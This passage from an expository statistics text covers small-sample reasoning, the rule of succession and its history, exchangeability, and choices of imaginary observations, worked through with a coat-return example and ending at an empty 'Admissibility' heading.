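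Tversky and Kahneman (1982) first studied professional researchers, in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, originally published in 1971. They asked people at two psychology meetings to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had produced a statistically significant result, meaning one that would be unlikely if there were no real effect. The respondents then estimated the probability that another 10 subjects, analysed separately, would also give a significant result. Their median answer was 85%. If the real effect is exactly as strong as it looked in the first experiment, the correct answer is about 47%, because the same effect is harder to tell from chance in a group half the size. Both groups of respondents were small, and Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers"?*, recommended a plan for repeating and extending the questionnaire.

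The best-known test uses two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. About half of all babies are boys, but the percentage varies from day to day. Over a year, which hospital records more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys? Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, put this question to 95 undergraduates:

| Answer | Students |
|---|---|
| The larger hospital | 21 |
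| The smaller hospital (correct) | 21 |
| About the same, within 5% | 53 |

With exactly 15 and 45 births a day, the binomial formula gives about 55 such days at the smaller hospital and 25 at the larger. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how probable a sample is by how closely it resembles the population. A day with 60% boys is equally far from the usual 50% at either hospital, so it seems equally probable at both. For the same reason, people think a coin is more likely to land heads, tails, heads, tails, tails, heads than to land three heads followed by three tails, although each sequence has a probability of 1/64. Someone who expects this would struggle to see three returned coats in a row as luck.

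Another of their problems bears more directly on the sample proportion. Two thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour and one third are another. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white, while a second person draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. The second person's evidence that the urn is mostly red is twice as strong, but most people think the first person's is much stronger, because 80% of the first sample is red and only 60% of the second. A red ball is twice as probable from a mostly red urn as from a mostly white one, and a white ball is half as probable, so each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and each white ball halves them. If both kinds of urn were equally probable beforehand, the first sample, with three more red balls than white, gives odds of 8 to 1, and the second, with four more, gives 16 to 1.

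The hospital result has been fairly stable. In the original 1972 version, according to *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, 10 of 50 participants gave the right answer. Eight of the nine problems from that 1972 paper gave the same pattern again in a much larger online experiment with 623 participants. Working scientists do better than students, but not well. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* reports that, of 44 scientists, 18 correctly chose the smaller hospital, 23 said that the two would be about the same, and 3 chose the larger. The comparison with the students also used a small sample, and its statistical power was 52%, so a study of this size would detect a real difference as large as the observed one only about half the time.

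The reason for the wrong answers is less certain. *The Equiprobability Bias from a Mathematical and Psychological Perspective* treats the hospital problem as a possible test of a different error, the habit of assuming that random outcomes must be equally likely. A student with this habit might answer "about the same" without having any belief about small samples. The wording of the question also affects the answers. *How do students reason about statistical sampling with computer simulations?* describes evidence that people do understand that larger samples generally give more accurate estimates, and gives as an example a differently worded question about the same two hospitals.

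In *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker tested 100 participants from science and social science backgrounds, who did considerably worse on questions that depended on sample size than on simple questions about probability. On items close to the originals, participants tended to prefer the answer that sample size didn't matter, but on others they asked for more data. Two items had the same wording except that the sample was too small to show an effect in one and large enough in the other, and participants were equally inclined to want more data in both. This suggests that people may know that a sample can be too small without being able to tell when it is. After training with samples of different sizes, participants were better at a related task, judging whether two samples came from the same population, and 38% reported that they had learned to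 wait for more data before answering.

Psychologists once rated such abilities more highly. Lejarraga and Hertwig recall that a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments found people's intuitions close enough to statistical theory that psychological models could be based on it. Tversky and Kahneman rejected that conclusion seven years later. Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) keep something of both views in *The naïve intuitive statistician*. They propose that people accurately describe the cases they have seen, but then uncritically take the properties of those cases as estimates for the population. The shop's owner would correctly remember that all three buyers returned the coat, and would err only in assuming that other buyers will do the same.

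Juslin and colleagues use this idea to explain why people are overconfident when they give ranges. Suppose someone estimates a range for the population of an unfamiliar city by recalling four similar cities and reporting the smallest and largest of their populations. If all five cities are random picks from the same group, the unfamiliar one is equally likely to take any of the five places in order of size. It will be the smallest or the largest two times in five, so the range will contain its population only 60% of the time, even if the person feels almost certain. Accurate memories don't prevent this, because four cities rarely include the extremes of the whole group.

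The same account explains why overconfidence depends on how researchers ask the question. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) starts from earlier findings that people can be fairly realistic when they judge the probability of a given statement but extremely overconfident when they have to produce a range. On average, the proportion of cities above some size is right in a small sample, but the gap between the smallest and largest is too narrow. Someone who relies on small samples for both tasks would therefore do much worse at the second.

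Juslin reports that the group tested the model's predictions on both published and new data. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found further support in four experiments on single-number guesses. Participants sometimes guessed values that, as questioning showed, they knew to be the least probable. This is easier to explain if they recall a few cases when asked, as many as short-term memory can hold, and calculate from those than if they consult a stored summary of everything they have seen, because the average of a few cases can be a value that almost never occurs. The 20% shops had a milder version of this problem, since none of their samples could show the true average.

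In problems like the one with the urn, people usually state odds far less extreme than the correct ones, which fits awkwardly with a general tendency to trust samples too much. Tversky and Kahneman report that researchers have repeatedly observed this and call it *conservatism*. People can thus give too much weight to the proportion in a small sample and too little to the evidence as a whole, especially when a large sample has an unremarkable proportion. Advice to be more cautious about every sample would correct the first error but make the second worse.

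### Unbiasedness and the holder of one sample

A good argument for the sample proportion is that its errors cancel out on average. Among the 1,000 shops, 512 estimates are too low by 20 points each, a total of 10,240 points. The other 488 are too high by the same total, so the average of all the estimates is exactly 20%. The sample proportion is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals the true rate, whatever that rate is.

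Other estimates are unbiased too. A shop could ignore its second and third buyers and report 100% if the first returned the coat and 0% otherwise. The average would still be 20%, but the variance would be three times as large. Among all unbiased estimates, the sample proportion has the smallest variance, and the proof uses the slope of the log-likelihood from the previous section. Call the slope S and any unbiased estimate T. The slope has an average of zero at the true rate. Because the average of T equals p for every p, a little calculus shows that the covariance of S and T (a measure of how far they vary together) is always 1. The square of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two variances, so

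$$\text{Var}(T) \ge \frac{1}{\text{Var}(S)} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the sample proportion, so no unbiased estimate can improve on it.

These properties are useful to anyone who combines many estimates. If the coat's manufacturer averages the reports from all 1,000 shops, the standard error falls from 23 points to 0.7, and the manufacturer learns the return rate almost exactly, even though every report was wrong. If each shop had instead adjusted its figure in a way that made it 10 points too high on average, the manufacturer's average would also be about 10 points too high, and collecting more reports would not correct this. Shops that pass on their records should therefore send the original counts, whatever estimate they prefer for themselves.

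A shop that uses only its own record can't offset its error with the errors of other shops. If none of its three buyers returned the coat and the true return rate is 20%, its estimate is 20 points too low, even if another shop's estimate is 13 points too high. The shop can't repeat its first three sales and average the results. It could reduce the error by waiting for more buyers, but then its sample would no longer be small.

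An unbiased estimate also has to be 0% when no buyer in the sample returns the coat and 100% when every buyer does, and these estimates cause the worst forecasts. If nobody ever returned the coat, every sample would contain no returns, so the estimate could average 0% only if it were 0% for such a sample. The same reasoning applies to 100%. A shop that doesn't want to rule out either result must therefore use a biased estimate. A biased estimate may also have smaller errors overall than the unbiased estimate with the smallest variance.

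The errors cancel only when averaged over all the samples the shop might have had. The shop with three returns already knows which sample it has, so it knows something about the direction of its error. A return rate can't exceed 100%, so an estimate of 100% can't be too low. Unless every buyer returns the coat, the estimate is too high, and only lowering it can improve it.

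## The rule of succession and how it is derived

The rule of succession estimates the probability that the next case is a success as

$$\frac{x+1}{n+2}$$

where x is the number of successes so far and n the number of cases. After three returns from three buyers, this gives 4/5, so the fourth buyer has an 80% chance of returning the coat and a 20% chance of keeping it. With two returns from three buyers the answer is 60%, and with none it is 20%. The estimate never reaches 0% or 100%, because the top of the fraction is always at least 1 and always smaller than the bottom.

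The 1,000 shops with a true return rate of 20% would have made better forecasts with this rule. Their average logarithmic penalty would be 0.57, compared with 0.69 for always forecasting 50% and an infinite penalty for the sample proportion. However, their forecasts would be biased upward, averaging 32% instead of 20%.

### From a uniform prior to 4/5

The rule follows from the method used for the three bags of balls, with a prior that covers every rate from 0 to 1. Suppose there are eleven possible return rates, 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, all equally probable before the first sale. Weighting each rate by its likelihood p³ and averaging gives an 83.7% chance that the fourth buyer returns the coat. With 101 possible rates, one for each whole percentage, the answer is 80.4%. As the gaps between the rates shrink, the answer approaches 80%.

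To get exactly 80%, we need a prior over a continuous range of rates. Under the *uniform prior*, the probability that the rate lies between two values equals the distance between them, so there is a 10% chance that it lies between 30% and 40%, and the same chance that it lies between 80% and 90%. Drawn as a curve, this prior is a flat line at height 1.

Multiplying the flat line by the likelihood leaves p³. The area under that curve is 1/4, and the total probability has to be 1, so we multiply by 4. The posterior for the coat is therefore the curve 4p³. The predictive probability is the average rate under this curve:

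$$\int_0^1 p \times 4p^3 \, dp = \frac{4}{5}$$

The same steps work for any sample. The area under the likelihood curve is 1/(n + 1), so the posterior is

$$f(p) = (n+1)\binom{n}{x}\,p^{x}(1-p)^{n-x}$$

Statisticians call this a *beta distribution* with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. To find its mean, we multiply by p and integrate. The extra p turns the curve into the likelihood for x + 1 successes among n + 1 cases, apart from a constant, and we already know the area under a likelihood curve. This gives

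$$\int_0^1 p\,f(p)\,dp = \frac{(n+1)\binom{n}{x}}{(n+2)\binom{n+1}{x+1}} = \frac{x+1}{n+2}$$

The last step uses the fact that the lower binomial coefficient is (n + 1)/(x + 1) times the upper one.

### Why the forecast is the mean and not the peak

A flat prior doesn't change the shape of the likelihood curve, so the posterior still peaks at the sample proportion. After three returns, the most probable return rate is still 100%. It may seem odd that the rule gives the fourth buyer only an 80% chance of returning the coat.

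The posterior for the coat is wide, so values away from its peak also contribute to the forecast. The table divides the posterior into four bands and shows how much each one adds.

| Return rate | Posterior probability | Average rate in the band | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 50% | 6.25% | 40% | 2.5 points |
| 50% to 80% | 34.71% | 68% | 23.7 points |
| 80% to 90% | 24.65% | 85% | 21.0 points |
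| 90% to 100% | 34.39% | 95% | 32.8 points |
| All rates | 100% | | 80.0 points |

There is about a two-thirds chance that the true rate is below 90%, and these lower rates pull the average down to 80%.

The best forecast under the logarithmic score is also the posterior mean, 80%, because averaging the expected penalty over the posterior replaces the true rate p with that mean.

The mean is the right summary only for a single buyer. The chance that the next two buyers both return the coat is the average of p², which is 2/3, slightly more than the square of the mean, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It is higher because a return by the fourth buyer is further evidence of a high return rate, which raises the fifth buyer's chance of returning the coat from 4/5 to 5/6 under the rule. Multiplying 4/5 by 5/6 also gives 2/3.

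### The same answer from random points

The rule can also be derived without calculus. Suppose each buyer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns the coat if the number is below the return rate. If the rate is 30%, a buyer's number is below 0.3 in 30% of cases, so this is equivalent to independent buyers with the same return rate. Under the uniform prior, the rate is also a random number between 0 and 1. The three buyers' numbers and the rate are then four random points on the same line.

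All three buyers returned the coat, so their points are to the left of the rate's point. The fourth buyer's point can land in any of five gaps: before the first of these three points, between the first and second, between the second and third, between the third and the rate, or beyond the rate. The buyer returns the coat if the point lands in any of the first four gaps. The gaps are equally probable, so the probability of a return is 4/5. In general, n cases and the rate leave n + 2 gaps, and x + 1 of them are to the left of the rate.

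The shop knows only the order of the points, so a new random point is equally likely to take any place in that order. If the shop could see the points, it would know which gaps were wide and should give a new point a higher chance of landing in those.

The same picture shows why the area under the likelihood curve is 1/(n + 1). Before the shop has sold anything, the rate's point is equally likely to come first, second, third or last among the four points. So the probability that none, one, two or all of the three buyers will return the coat is 1/4 in each case. With four buyers, each count has a probability of 1/5. Four returns in a row therefore have a probability of 1/5 and three in a row have a probability of 1/4, so if the first three buyers return the coat, the probability that the fourth will too is (1/5)/(1/4) = 4/5.

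### One imaginary success and one imaginary failure

Bending the line into a circle shows where the 1 and the 2 in the formula come from. The circle needs a starting point to mark a rate of zero, and we can choose this at random too. The circle now has n + 2 points, which divide it into n + 2 arcs. We assign each arc to the point where it begins, going clockwise. A new buyer returns the coat if the buyer's point lands on the stretch that runs clockwise from the starting point to the rate. That stretch consists of x + 1 arcs, one for the starting point and one for each of the x successes. The other arcs belong to the failures and the rate.

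The starting point therefore counts as one extra success, and the rate as one extra failure. The shop can get the same answer by adding two imaginary buyers, one who returned the coat and one who kept it, then taking the ordinary proportion. With three real returns and one imaginary return, that is four out of five buyers. These *imaginary observations* represent the uniform prior, and other priors can correspond to different numbers of them.

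The formula is also a weighted average of the sample proportion and 1/2:

$$\frac{x+1}{n+2} = \frac{n}{n+2}\times\frac{x}{n} \;+\; \frac{2}{n+2}\times\frac{1}{2}$$

For the coat, this is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. The weight on 1/2 falls as the sample grows:

| Returns | Weight on the sample proportion | Weight on 1/2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 10 of 10 | 83% | 17% | 92% |
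| 100 of 100 | 98% | 2% | 99% |
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 99.98% | 0.02% | 99.99% |

The rule moves the sample proportion towards 1/2, unless it is already exactly 1/2, in which case the rule leaves it unchanged. With large samples the rule makes almost no difference.

The rule of succession changes the order of the three medical treatments in the MIT slides. The treatment that cured 3 of 3 patients falls from 100% to 80%, and from first place to last. The one that cured 19 of 20 falls from 95% to 90.9%, and the one that cured 90,000 of 100,000 stays at 90.0%. The treatment with 20 patients is now narrowly ahead, although a patient who disliked uncertainty might still prefer the one with 100,000.

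### Bayes, Price and Laplace

The random points on a line come from a thought experiment in Thomas Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*. Bayes imagined a level square table on which a ball is equally likely to stop anywhere. The first ball's position determines the probability of success, and each later ball counts as a success if it stops on a chosen side of the first.

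Bayes used the table to find the probability that the rate lies between any two given values, which is an area under the beta posterior. The essay doesn't give the formula for the next case, but it contains an argument for the uniform prior. Bayes reasoned that if we know nothing about an event, we have no reason to expect one number of successes more than another in a given number of trials. On the table every number of successes is equally probable, so Bayes concluded that the table was a fair model for any such event.

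Bayes died in 1761, and his friend Richard Price found the essay among his papers. Price sent it to the Royal Society in 1763, and according to the historian Todhunter, it appeared in print the next year. The work was probably much older. In *The Rule of Succession*, Zabell (1989) points to a 1749 book in which David Hartley mentions an "ingenious Friend" with a solution to this problem. One of Bayes's notebooks also has a proof of a rule from the essay, between entries dated 1746 and 1749. Price reports that Bayes came to doubt whether everyone would accept the starting assumption about the rate, which may explain the delay in publication.

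Price added an appendix with worked examples. For an event that has happened three times without failing, Price gives odds of 15 to 1 that its probability is more than one half. This is easy to confuse with the rule of succession, which gives odds of 4 to 1 that the event will happen next time. Both figures come from the curve 4p³. Price's odds come from the area under the curve above one half, which is 15/16, and the rule's odds come from the mean, which is 4/5.

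In another of Price's examples, someone hears ten blanks and one prize drawn in a lottery. The observed ratio of blanks to prizes is 10 to 1, but the chance that the true ratio lies between 9 to 1 and 11 to 1 is only about 7.7%. With 100 blanks and 10 prizes, the chance is still only 25%. Price concluded that the observed ratio is a good guide when both counts are large, but that we shall be "greatly deceived" if we rely on it when either is small.

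Laplace reached the same problem in 1774 and went on to predict the next event. Gill (2021) explains in *Laplace's "Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens"* that Laplace treated the possible causes of an event as equally probable and assumed that events are independent given the cause. To find the probability of the next event, he could then take its probability under each cause, weight it by the probability of that cause after the first event, and add the results. In the coat example, the causes are the possible return rates.

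Bayes's essay had little immediate influence. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes Laplace's paper as the first widely read account of how to reason from events to their causes. Laplace later applied the rule to the chance of another sunrise, and this example drew more ridicule than any other. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan popularised Laplace's approach in Britain, and the logician John Venn attacked it. Venn refused to call the rule a rule of induction and gave it its present name.

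### An urn of any size

The derivations so far allow the return rate to be any number between 0 and 1, which makes sense for an unlimited number of buyers. Suppose instead that the manufacturer made only five coats. The shop has sold three, and all three were returned. The unknown is now the number of returns among all five buyers, which can be any whole number from 0 to 5. By analogy with the uniform prior, we can give each of these six possibilities a prior probability of 1/6.

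| Returns among all five buyers | Chance that the first three all return | Posterior | Chance that the fourth returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/15 | 0 |
| 4 | 4/10 | 4/15 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 10/15 | 1 |

There are ten ways to choose three buyers out of five, and all ten are equally likely to be the first three. If three of the five buyers return the coat, one of the ten choices contains only buyers who return it. If four return it, four of the choices do, and if all five return it, all ten do. The predictive probability is 4/15 × 1/2 + 10/15 × 1 = 12/15, which is 4/5 again.

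In the 1790s, the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon Lhuilier proved that the rule of succession holds for an urn of any size. *Sur les probabilités* considers an urn with an unknown mixture of white and black tickets, where every mixture is equally probable beforehand. If someone draws n tickets without putting them back and x of them are white, the probability that the next ticket is white is (x + 1)/(n + 2).

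They found this remarkable because it doesn't hold if each ticket goes back into the urn. With four tickets, three white draws would then give an 88.5% chance of a fourth. The chance is 83.7% with ten tickets and 80.4% with 100. The last two figures match those for 11 and 101 possible return rates, since the share of white tickets in an urn of ten is also limited to multiples of 10%.

Zabell lists others who rediscovered the result: the Russian mathematician Ostrogradskii, Bishop Charles Terrot of Edinburgh and the English philosopher C. D. Broad, who published it in 1918. The result suits many real investigations better than Laplace's version because they draw without replacement. In Zabell's example, a person recording the colours of ravens tags each bird to avoid counting it twice. The result also answers the objection to giving a probability to an unknown probability, because the unknown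 in the urn is a number of tickets, which anyone could check by emptying it.

Prevost and Lhuilier also worked out the chances for several further draws. If all n cases so far are successes, the chance that the next r are successes too is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+r+1}$$

After three returns, this probability is 4/5 for the next buyer, 4/14 or 29% for the next ten, and 4/101 or about 4% for the next 97. So if the coat will have only 100 buyers in all, the shop should expect a fourth return but also be almost certain that somebody will keep the coat. Broad pointed out this consequence, and his contemporaries saw it as a serious setback for attempts to justify general laws by probability.

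### Exchangeability and de Finetti's formula

A finite urn and an unlimited series of buyers give the same answer because of exchangeability, the condition that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. If two of three buyers return their coats, for example, the one kept coat is equally likely to be the first, second or third. The English logician W. E. Johnson introduced exchangeability in 1924, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it further.

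If a series is exchangeable, the probabilities of the different counts determine the probability of every sequence, whatever produced the results. Suppose there is a 1/5 chance that exactly three of four buyers return their coats. The one kept coat can come in any of four positions, and exchangeability makes these four sequences equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/20.

Tickets drawn from the urn are exchangeable, and so are buyers who decide independently at an unknown rate. In both cases, the priors make every count equally probable. The two models therefore give the same probability to every possible sequence, and they have to agree about the next case. Zabell illustrates this with a sequence of four results in which only the second is a failure. Applying the rule at each step gives

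$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{2}{4}\times\frac{3}{5} = \frac{1}{20}$$

as before.

Exchangeability alone does not give the rule of succession, because the counts might not be equally probable. De Finetti published a more general formula in 1937. For the coat, let ω₃ be the probability, before any sales, that exactly three of the first four buyers return it, and let ω₄ be the probability that all four do. After three returns, there are only two ways the next sale can turn out. Four returns in a row had a probability of ω₄. Three returns followed by a kept coat had a probability of ω₃/4, because the kept coat could equally well have come in any of the four positions. The chance of a fourth return is therefore

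$$\frac{\omega_4}{\omega_4 + \omega_3/4} = \frac{4}{4 + \omega_3/\omega_4}$$

The same argument for x successes among n cases gives

$$\frac{x+1}{\,n+2+(n-x+1)\left(\dfrac{\omega_x}{\omega_{x+1}}-1\right)}$$

where ω with a subscript is the probability of that many successes among the first n + 1 cases. If x and x + 1 successes are equally probable, the bracket is zero and the formula becomes the rule of succession. The next table shows what happens to the coat under other assumptions.

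| What the shop believed about the first four buyers | ω₃/ω₄ | Chance of a fourth return |
|---|---|---|
| Four returns are twice as probable as three | 1/2 | 89% |
| Three and four returns are equally probable | 1 | 80% |
| Each buyer decides by tossing a fair coin | 4 | 50% |
| Three returns are ten times as probable as four | 10 | 29% |
| Exactly three will return the coat | infinite | 0% |

With the fair coins, the shop already knows the rate, so it learns nothing from the three returns. In the last row, the shop might know that exactly three of the four coats in a box have a broken zip and that buyers return only those. Each return then makes the next one less probable. Venn used examples like this against the rule of succession, and Zabell points out that de Finetti's formula covers them.

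De Finetti had also proved, in 1931, that if a series stays exchangeable however long it continues, it behaves exactly as if each case were independent at some fixed but unknown rate. This gives the shop another justification for the binomial model with a prior. The shop only has to judge that the order of the buyers is irrelevant, however many buyers there might be, and doesn't have to believe that a fixed return rate exists.

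### What has to be true for the rule to hold

The rule gives the right probability after a particular sample if the n cases in the sample and the next case are exchangeable, and if x and x + 1 successes among these n + 1 cases were equally probable beforehand. It holds after every possible sample only if all the counts were equally probable, as they are with a uniform prior or with Prevost and Lhuilier's urn. With a large sample, neighbouring counts often have nearly the same probability under other priors too, and the rule is then approximately right.

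Exchangeability fails if the fourth buyer differs from the first three in a way the shop knows about, for example if the first three were friends and the fourth is a stranger. It also fails if the shop corrects a misleading size label after the third sale.

The rule also assumes that there are two possible outcomes and that the shop has chosen them sensibly. Johnson extended it to any number of outcomes, as Laplace and De Morgan had done earlier. With t possible outcomes, the estimated probability of one that has occurred x times in n trials is (x + 1)/(n + t). Suppose the shop distinguishes between buyers who keep the coat, return it for a refund or exchange it for another size. If the first three buyers all wanted refunds, the estimated chance that the fourth will too is 4/6, or 67%. If the shop had combined keeping and exchanging into one outcome, the estimate would have been 4/5, or 80%.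 The estimates differ because treating three outcomes equally is a different prior from treating two equally.

The assumption about the counts is the hardest to defend for a real coat. It implies that the first buyer had a 50% chance of returning it, and that a return rate above 90% was as probable as one below 10%. A shop that had never sold clothes and didn't know how often people return them might accept this. But if about one in ten of a shop's earlier coats had come back, it would have considered four returns from the first four buyers much less probable than exactly three, and de Finetti's formula would then give a fourth return a probability below 80%.

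## How many imaginary observations to add

Laplace's rule adds one imaginary return and one imaginary kept coat to the shop's records. The shop could instead add half of each, or two of each, and its estimate would then be

$$\frac{x+c}{n+2c}$$

where c is the number of imaginary successes and also the number of imaginary failures. Because the two numbers are equal, the estimate moves from the sample proportion towards 1/2, and it moves further when c is larger. Five values of c are in common use.

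| c | Usual name of the estimate | Weight on the sample proportion (three buyers) | Estimate after three returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sample proportion | 100% | 100% |
| 1/2 | Jeffreys, or Krichevsky–Trofimov | 75% | 87.5% |
| √n/2 (0.87 for three buyers) | Minimax | 63% | 82% |
| 1 | Laplace | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | Wilson, or Agresti–Coull | 43% | 71% |

### What each value assumes

Every positive value of c corresponds to a prior whose curve is proportional to

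$$p^{\,c-1}(1-p)^{\,c-1}$$

Multiplying this prior by the likelihood raises the exponents to x + c − 1 and n − x + c − 1. The result is a beta distribution with mean (x + c)/(n + 2c). With c = 1 the prior is flat, as Laplace assumed. A larger c gives the prior a hump at 50%, and a smaller c makes it U-shaped, with more weight on rates near 0% and 100%.

As c approaches zero, almost all the weight moves toward p = 0 and p = 1. The limiting curve, 1/(p(1 − p)), is called *Haldane's prior* after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Its area is infinite, so it isn't a true probability distribution, but the estimates still approach the sample proportion, which gives the sample proportion a Bayesian interpretation. This prior suits someone who is almost sure that a feature is present in every case or in none, such as a manufacturing fault that affects either the whole production run or no coats. One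 faulty coat would then be good evidence that the rest are faulty too. The assumption is much less plausible for returns, because they depend on buyers' tastes and sizes.

The case for c = 1/2 starts from the same problem of scale that affects areas under the likelihood curve. A prior that is flat for the return rate p is not flat for p², so two shops that both claim to know nothing can still disagree if they use different scales. In 1946 the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same prior on every scale. It makes the prior proportional to the standard deviation of the slope of the log-likelihood. A change of scale multiplies this slope and the height of a probability curve by the same factor, so the two shops would agree. For the binomial model the standard deviation is √(n/(p(1 − p))), so the prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the curve for c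 = 1/2.

Jeffreys's prior gives a 41% probability to rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 20% under the flat prior. Kalina (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis*, advises against values of c below 1 because the posterior can then concentrate at 0% or 100% when the counts are very small. After three returns, the posterior under Jeffreys's prior does rise to infinity at 100%. This matters less for a forecast, which uses the posterior mean, and the posterior under the flat prior also peaks at 100%, although at a finite height. Statisticians often call both priors "non-informative", a term Kalina considers misleading because neither prior reproduces the sample proportion.

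The American mathematician Edwin Bidwell Wilson derived a general formula in 1927 by a different method. It adds z²/2 imaginary successes and as many failures, where z is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the level of confidence the researcher wants. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and z²/2 is 1.92, which people usually round to 2. Lewis and Sauro quote Wilson's explanation that the choice of z reflects "our readiness to gamble on the typicalness of our realized experience", so a researcher who is less ready to gamble chooses a larger z and adds more imaginary observations.

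In 1998, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull used Wilson's estimate as the centre of a range for the population rate. The range works well, but Lewis and Sauro see no reason why its centre should also be the best single estimate, and they thank Agresti for warning them about this.

Medical statisticians add imaginary observations because they often compare two groups by dividing the risk in one by the risk in the other, which is impossible if nobody in the second group fell ill. *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (Wei, He and Tong, 2021) describes a review of physical distancing and COVID-19 in which six of the seven studies had this problem. Earlier researchers dealt with it by using c = 1/2 or c = 1.

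The choice of c matters more when estimating 1/p than in a forecast. Suppose none of the shop's three buyers returned the coat, and the shop wants to know how many coats it sells for each return, which is 1/p. The estimate is 8 with c = 1/2 and 5 with c = 1, even though the estimated return rates, 12.5% and 20%, differ by only 7.5 percentage points. A correction that works well for p can also work poorly for 1/p. In simulations, Wei and colleagues found that adding equal numbers of successes and failures gave poor estimates of 1/p when p was 98%, and they generally preferred to add only imaginary successes.

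It is also possible to accept the formula without accepting a prior. Jung, in *Shrinkage Estimation of Proportion via Logit Penalty*, notes that it gives the highest point of the log-likelihood after adding

$$c \ln\big(p(1-p)\big)$$

This term penalises extreme rates, and the penalty becomes infinite at 0% and 100%. A statistician can then treat c as a setting that controls how cautious the estimates are, and judge it by how well they perform.

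Jung mainly studies a different correction, which lowers the sample proportion by multiplying it by 1 − 1/n². After three returns, this gives a return rate of 89%. But if the shop had counted kept coats as successes, the estimated rate of keeping would have stayed at zero, implying a return rate of 100%. Adding c to both counts avoids this inconsistency because the estimated rates of returning and keeping always add up to 100%.

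### Squared error at each true rate

To compare the estimates, we can calculate their *mean squared error*, the average squared distance from the true rate over repeated samples. This is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias. The number of successes has a variance of np(1 − p), and dividing by n + 2c reduces the variance to np(1 − p)/(n + 2c)². The average estimate is (np + c)/(n + 2c), so the bias is

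$$\frac{np+c}{n+2c}-p=\frac{c(1-2p)}{n+2c}$$

and the mean squared error is

$$\frac{np(1-p)+c^2(1-2p)^2}{(n+2c)^2}$$

With c = 0 this becomes p(1 − p)/n, the variance of the sample proportion.

A larger c reduces the variance but increases the bias, except at a true rate of 50%, where there is no bias. For the shops with three buyers and a true return rate of 20%, Laplace's estimate has a bias of 12 percentage points. Even so, its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 18 points, compared with 23 for the sample proportion.

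The next table gives typical errors, in percentage points, for samples of five. The last row is calculated by averaging the mean squared error over all rates from 0% to 100%, treated as equally common, and then taking the square root.

| True rate | c = 0 | c = 1/2 | c = 1 | c = √5/2 ≈ 1.12 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.4 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 15.5 | 12.4 |
| 20% or 80% | 17.9 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 | 16.6 |
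| 10% or 90% | 13.4 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| 0% or 100% | 0 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 22.2 |
| All rates equally common | 18.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 15.5 | 16.4 |

The sample proportion has its largest error when the true probability is 1/2 and its smallest when it is 0 or 1. If every buyer returns the coat, the sample proportion is always exactly right, while each correction pulls the estimate below the true value of 1. With c = 2, the error is smallest near 1/2 and largest at 0 and 1.

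To find where Laplace's estimate becomes better than the sample proportion, we compare the two formulas for the error. Since (1 − 2p)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), Laplace's estimate has the smaller error when

$$\frac{1+(n-4)\,p(1-p)}{(n+2)^2}<\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

which simplifies to

$$p(1-p)>\frac{n}{8n+4}$$

For five cases the right-hand side is 5/44, so Laplace's estimate is more accurate for true rates between about 13% and 87%, and the sample proportion is more accurate outside that range. These limits change little with sample size, from 12% and 88% for three cases towards 15% and 85% as the sample grows. In large samples both errors are small and nearly equal, so it matters little which estimate the shop uses.

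If all true rates are equally common, the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. The average mean squared error is then 1/(6n) for the sample proportion and 1/(6(n + 2)) for Laplace's estimate. The ratio is n/(n + 2), which is 60% for three cases, 71% for five and 98% for 100. For any c, the average is

$$\frac{n+2c^2}{6(n+2c)^2}$$

which is smallest at c = 1 for every sample size. This has to be so, because Laplace's estimate is the mean of the posterior under a flat prior, and the mean minimises the average squared distance.

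A shop that doesn't want to assume anything about how common different rates are could choose c to make the largest possible error as small as it can. Statisticians call such an estimate *minimax*. We can write the mean squared error as

$$\frac{c^2+(n-4c^2)\,p(1-p)}{(n+2c)^2}$$

If 4c² = n, the term containing p disappears, and the error is 1/(4(√n + 1)²) at every rate. This is why the column for c = √5/2 never changes.

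No estimate has a smaller worst-case error than the one with c = √n/2. Its error is the same at every rate, so an estimate with a smaller worst case would have a lower error at every rate, and therefore a lower average error under any prior. But the estimate with c = √n/2 is the posterior mean for a particular prior, and no estimate has a lower average error under that prior.

The minimax estimate is reasonable for a handful of buyers but less attractive for large samples. With 100 buyers, it adds five imaginary returns and five imaginary kept coats, and it is more accurate than the sample proportion only for return rates between 29% and 71%. With 10,000 buyers, it adds 50 of each, and the range shrinks to between 43% and 57%. For a coat with an unusually high or low return rate, the shop would give up accuracy to improve on the sample proportion's worst case, a return rate of 50%. The choice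 c = √n/2 is also hard to interpret as a belief about coats, because what the shop believed beforehand doesn't depend on the number of buyers in the sample.

### Admissibility

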